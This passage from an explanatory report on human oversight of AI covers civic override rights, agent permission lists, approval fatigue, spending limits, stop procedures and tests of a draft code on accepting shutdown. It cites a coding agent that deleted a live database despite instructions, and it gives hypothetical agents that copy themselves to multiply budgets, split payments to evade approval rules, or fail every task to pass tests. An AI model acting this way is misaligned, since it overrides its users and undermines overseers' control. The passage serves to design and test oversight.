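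An invented example shows how much the last two can differ. In 1,000 scans, the AI makes 50 mistakes. The radiologist corrects 30 of them but wrongly overrules ten correct results, which leaves 30 mistakes, so oversight has reduced errors by 40%. But if the same radiologist would have made only 25 mistakes without the AI, there is no synergy between them, and the hospital would get more accurate diagnoses by switching the tool off.

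This standard is better than counting overrides, but it requires a trustworthy record of which diagnoses were right. Where serious harm is rare, an inspector may wait years for enough cases.

### A right to override for city systems

Article 14 gives the power to intervene to overseers, and the people whom a system affects may have no say. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes a way for residents to interrupt the software that runs traffic lights, heating and power grids, through a civic board. It has three levels:

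| Level | Who may act | Reason | Longest pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The engineer on duty | An immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| 2 | A designated city official | Fairness, accessibility or service readings pass a threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | A board that includes community representatives | Material, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

During a pause, the system switches to the safe state defined for its service, a fallback that engineers have already tested. Traffic lights, for example, go to fixed timings with a pedestrian phase in every cycle.

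The proposal also turns unfairness into a number. For power cuts, the disparity ratio is:

disparity = share of its demand that the protected group loses ÷ share of its demand that everyone else loses

In a simulated shortage, the ordinary controller cut off customers with medical or accessibility needs far more than others, producing a ratio of 5.61 against an illustrative threshold of 1.2. The override lowered the ratio to 0.69 without changing the total amount of power cut. In another simulation, the typical pedestrian's wait fell from about 90 seconds to 56, while the average vehicle's delay rose by six seconds. In a third, keeping a community centre warm for older visitors during two evening hours used an extra 77 kilowatt-hours.

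All the data were synthetic, and the city staff and community groups who advised on the project didn't endorse any of the thresholds. The ratio also protects only one group. At 0.69, the other customers lose a share of their power about 1.45 times as large as the protected group's, which would break the same limit if it applied in both directions. That imbalance may be right when the protected group includes clinics, but somebody has to decide that openly.

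The published algorithm also applies the fallback and starts a timer when a reading passes its threshold, but no step keeps the fallback in place until the timer runs out. As written, it would return control to the original software as soon as the ratio dropped below 1.2, and the unfair cuts could begin again. A workload trigger with a single threshold can cause the same loop. The algorithm also switches to the fallback automatically, whereas the three levels describe powers that people may choose to use.

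### Permission lists for software agents

A software agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out many steps using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a company database. It can change an outside system before anyone reviews the result. Prabhakar, Tarun Adarsh R S and colleagues note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) that existing policies often don't directly address who has authority over agents or how people can intervene.

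*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) divides an agent's authority into four sets: the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Tools and actions need separate rules because one tool can perform many actions. A bank's software, for instance, both displays a balance and sends money.

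A permission list writes this authority down. The table shows an invented one for an agent that handles a company's bills.

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read invoices and purchase orders | Allowed |
| Draft an email to a supplier | Allowed |
| Pay an approved supplier up to €500 | Allowed, up to €2,000 a day in total |
| Pay a larger amount, or pay a new supplier | Needs approval from a named employee |
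| Change a supplier's bank details | Forbidden |
| Anything else | Forbidden |

The last row matters most because a list that names only forbidden actions permits everything its writer forgot. The writer also has to consider combinations of permissions. An agent that may read confidential files and send emails can leak the files, even if each permission looks harmless alone.

The list works only if something outside the model enforces it. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted an entrepreneur's live database. He had told it repeatedly not to change anything, but it was still technically able to delete the data. Replit responded by separating the databases that agents use for development from the live ones. Knight Capital's limit had failed for a similar reason, because it wasn't connected to anything that could enforce it.

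### Approval before consequential actions

Many agents apply a consent rule repeatedly by requesting approval before each consequential action. The rule has to define "consequential", and useful criteria include whether the action is irreversible, spends money, reaches people outside the company or affects many records at once. The request should show the exact action, such as "pay €1,840 to this account". Approving a plan is a weaker check than approving each step, because the agent may depart from the plan. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

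Approvals should also expire. If an employee approves a payment at nine and the supplier withdraws the invoice at noon, the agent shouldn't be able to use the approval at five. If the employee never answers a request for approval, the agent should leave the bill unpaid and report it.

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published some of the few figures on what users do with such requests:

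- In October 2025 it reported that a sandbox, which restricts the files and websites an agent can reach, had cut permission requests by 84% in its own use.
- In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), it reported that new users let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among users with around 750 sessions behind them, the figure was above 40%.
- The same study found that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns (a turn is the work it does between two messages from the user), compared with about 9% for experienced users.
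- In March 2026 it reported that users approved 93% of permission requests.

The 93% approval rate doesn't show that users were careless, because a user who refuses the worst 7% of requests has the same rate as one who refuses 7% at random. Clinicians' override rates likewise didn't show whether the clinicians were right.

None of these figures measures how many requests people read, either. A company could measure this by occasionally inserting a request that nobody should approve, much like AESIA's forced errors, and blocking the action whatever the user answers.

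### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents make this problem worse over time. The user of an agent has to get work done and also supervise the software that does it. The agent produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can review them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. Users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

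People who oversee automated systems get less practice at the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", drawing on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation erodes the skills people need when it fails. They also warn of a feedback loop, because developers often train models on human feedback, and poor oversight could make that feedback worse.

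*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, or from users' own accounts. Anthropic's figures only partly fit its argument, because experienced users approve more automatically, as the paper predicts, but also interrupt more often. They may be moving from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. That could be a sensible use of limited attention, though the figures don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

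The proposed remedies include deliberate friction at important points, displays that help people catch up on what the agent has done, training to recognise fatigue, rotating overseers, and having people keep using their own skills. Some of these are easy to turn into rules. For example, an inspector can check that nobody reviews requests for more than an hour without a break, or that every developer writes some code without the agent each month. Friction is harder to get right, because every extra question adds to the fatigue it is meant to prevent. If a permission list covers the minor cases, overseers can give more attention to the important ones.

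### Spending and time limits

Budgets limit the damage when approval fails. The bill-paying agent's unapproved payments can lose the company at most €2,000 a day, however bad its decisions are. But the limit has to apply to the company's account, not to each agent. If the agent can copy itself until ten are running, each with its own allowance, the real limit is €20,000 a day.

A budget should count commitments as well as completed payments. Otherwise an agent could sign up for a subscription that costs €10 today and €5,000 over the next year. Money is also the wrong unit for some harms, so the agent may need separate limits on the emails it sends or the records it changes.

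Time limits stop an agent that is stuck, for example one that keeps retrying a failed login. The rule has to state what counts toward the limit. If waiting time counts, an agent that has two hours for a task and waits three hours for an employee's approval will run out of time before it can use the answer. One solution is to limit working time to two hours and give the whole task a separate deadline, after which the agent needs a new instruction.

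### Stopping halfway through

Stopping an agent immediately can leave its work half finished and cause mistakes. Suppose an employee presses stop after the agent has told the bank to pay an invoice but before it has recorded the payment. The company's books still show the invoice as unpaid, so somebody pays it again.

Database engineers have a partial answer in the transaction, a group of changes that a database makes completely or not at all. If something interrupts a transaction, the database discards the unfinished changes. This works inside one database but can't recall a bank transfer or an email. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed handling long jobs as a series of smaller transactions, each paired with an action that compensates for it. For example, cancelling a hotel booking compensates for making it, although the hotel may keep a fee.

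For the bill-paying agent, the stop rule could read as follows:

| When the stop arrives | What should happen |
|---|---|
| While the agent is reading invoices | Nothing more |
| While it is updating the books | The database discards the unfinished entry |
| After it has ordered a payment but before the bank replies | A separate program asks the bank for the result and records it |
| After it has sent an email | The email goes on a list for the employee to deal with |

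In every case, the agent should start no new action after, say, one second, and the stop should also apply to its copies and any jobs it has scheduled for later. The employee may have pressed stop because the agent was malfunctioning, and a faulty agent can't be relied on to clean up after itself, so a separate program does it. The list of unfinished work lets the person see what they have just taken over. The pilots at Nagoya had no warning that gave them this information.

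An inspector can test all this by stopping the agent at every stage of a trial run and comparing the books, the bank account and the outbox.

### Microsoft's draft code

Permission lists and stop rules restrict an agent from outside, while Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, describes how the company's models should behave. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft wasn't yet using the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

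| Term | How an inspector could test it | What still needs a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Accept shutdown | Send stop commands at random moments and log everything the model does afterwards | How quickly it must stop, and which closing steps it may finish |
| Fail rather than work around the rules | Set tasks that are impossible within the rules, and count how often the model reports failure | What counts as a workaround |
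| Put human control above finishing a task | Set tasks in which an authorised person's instruction prevents completion | Whose control, and over what |

Shutdown is the easiest to test because the log shows what happened. As with the fuel aid's simulated leaks, thousands of trials without a failure would show that failures are rare in similar conditions, but not that the model is generally disposed to accept shutdown. The company should also be able to end the program and revoke its passwords without the model's cooperation.

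"Work around" is less clear. If the rule is "send no payment above €500 without approval", an agent that splits a €900 bill into two payments defeats the rule's purpose while obeying its wording. If the rule is "don't contact customers" and the agent updates a public web page that customers read, reasonable inspectors could disagree about whether it worked around the rule. They could settle such cases in advance with a list of examples, or have several judges rate the logs independently, as the EU does with its videos of sleepy drivers.

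"Human control" is the hardest term to test, for much the same reason as Billings's "command". Two employees may give the agent conflicting instructions, or a manager may order something that company policy forbids. The code must rank sources of authority before anyone can mark the model's answer right or wrong.

A model that gave up on every task would pass the first two tests. The inspector should therefore include tasks that look difficult but are possible within the rules, and set a minimum number that the model must complete.
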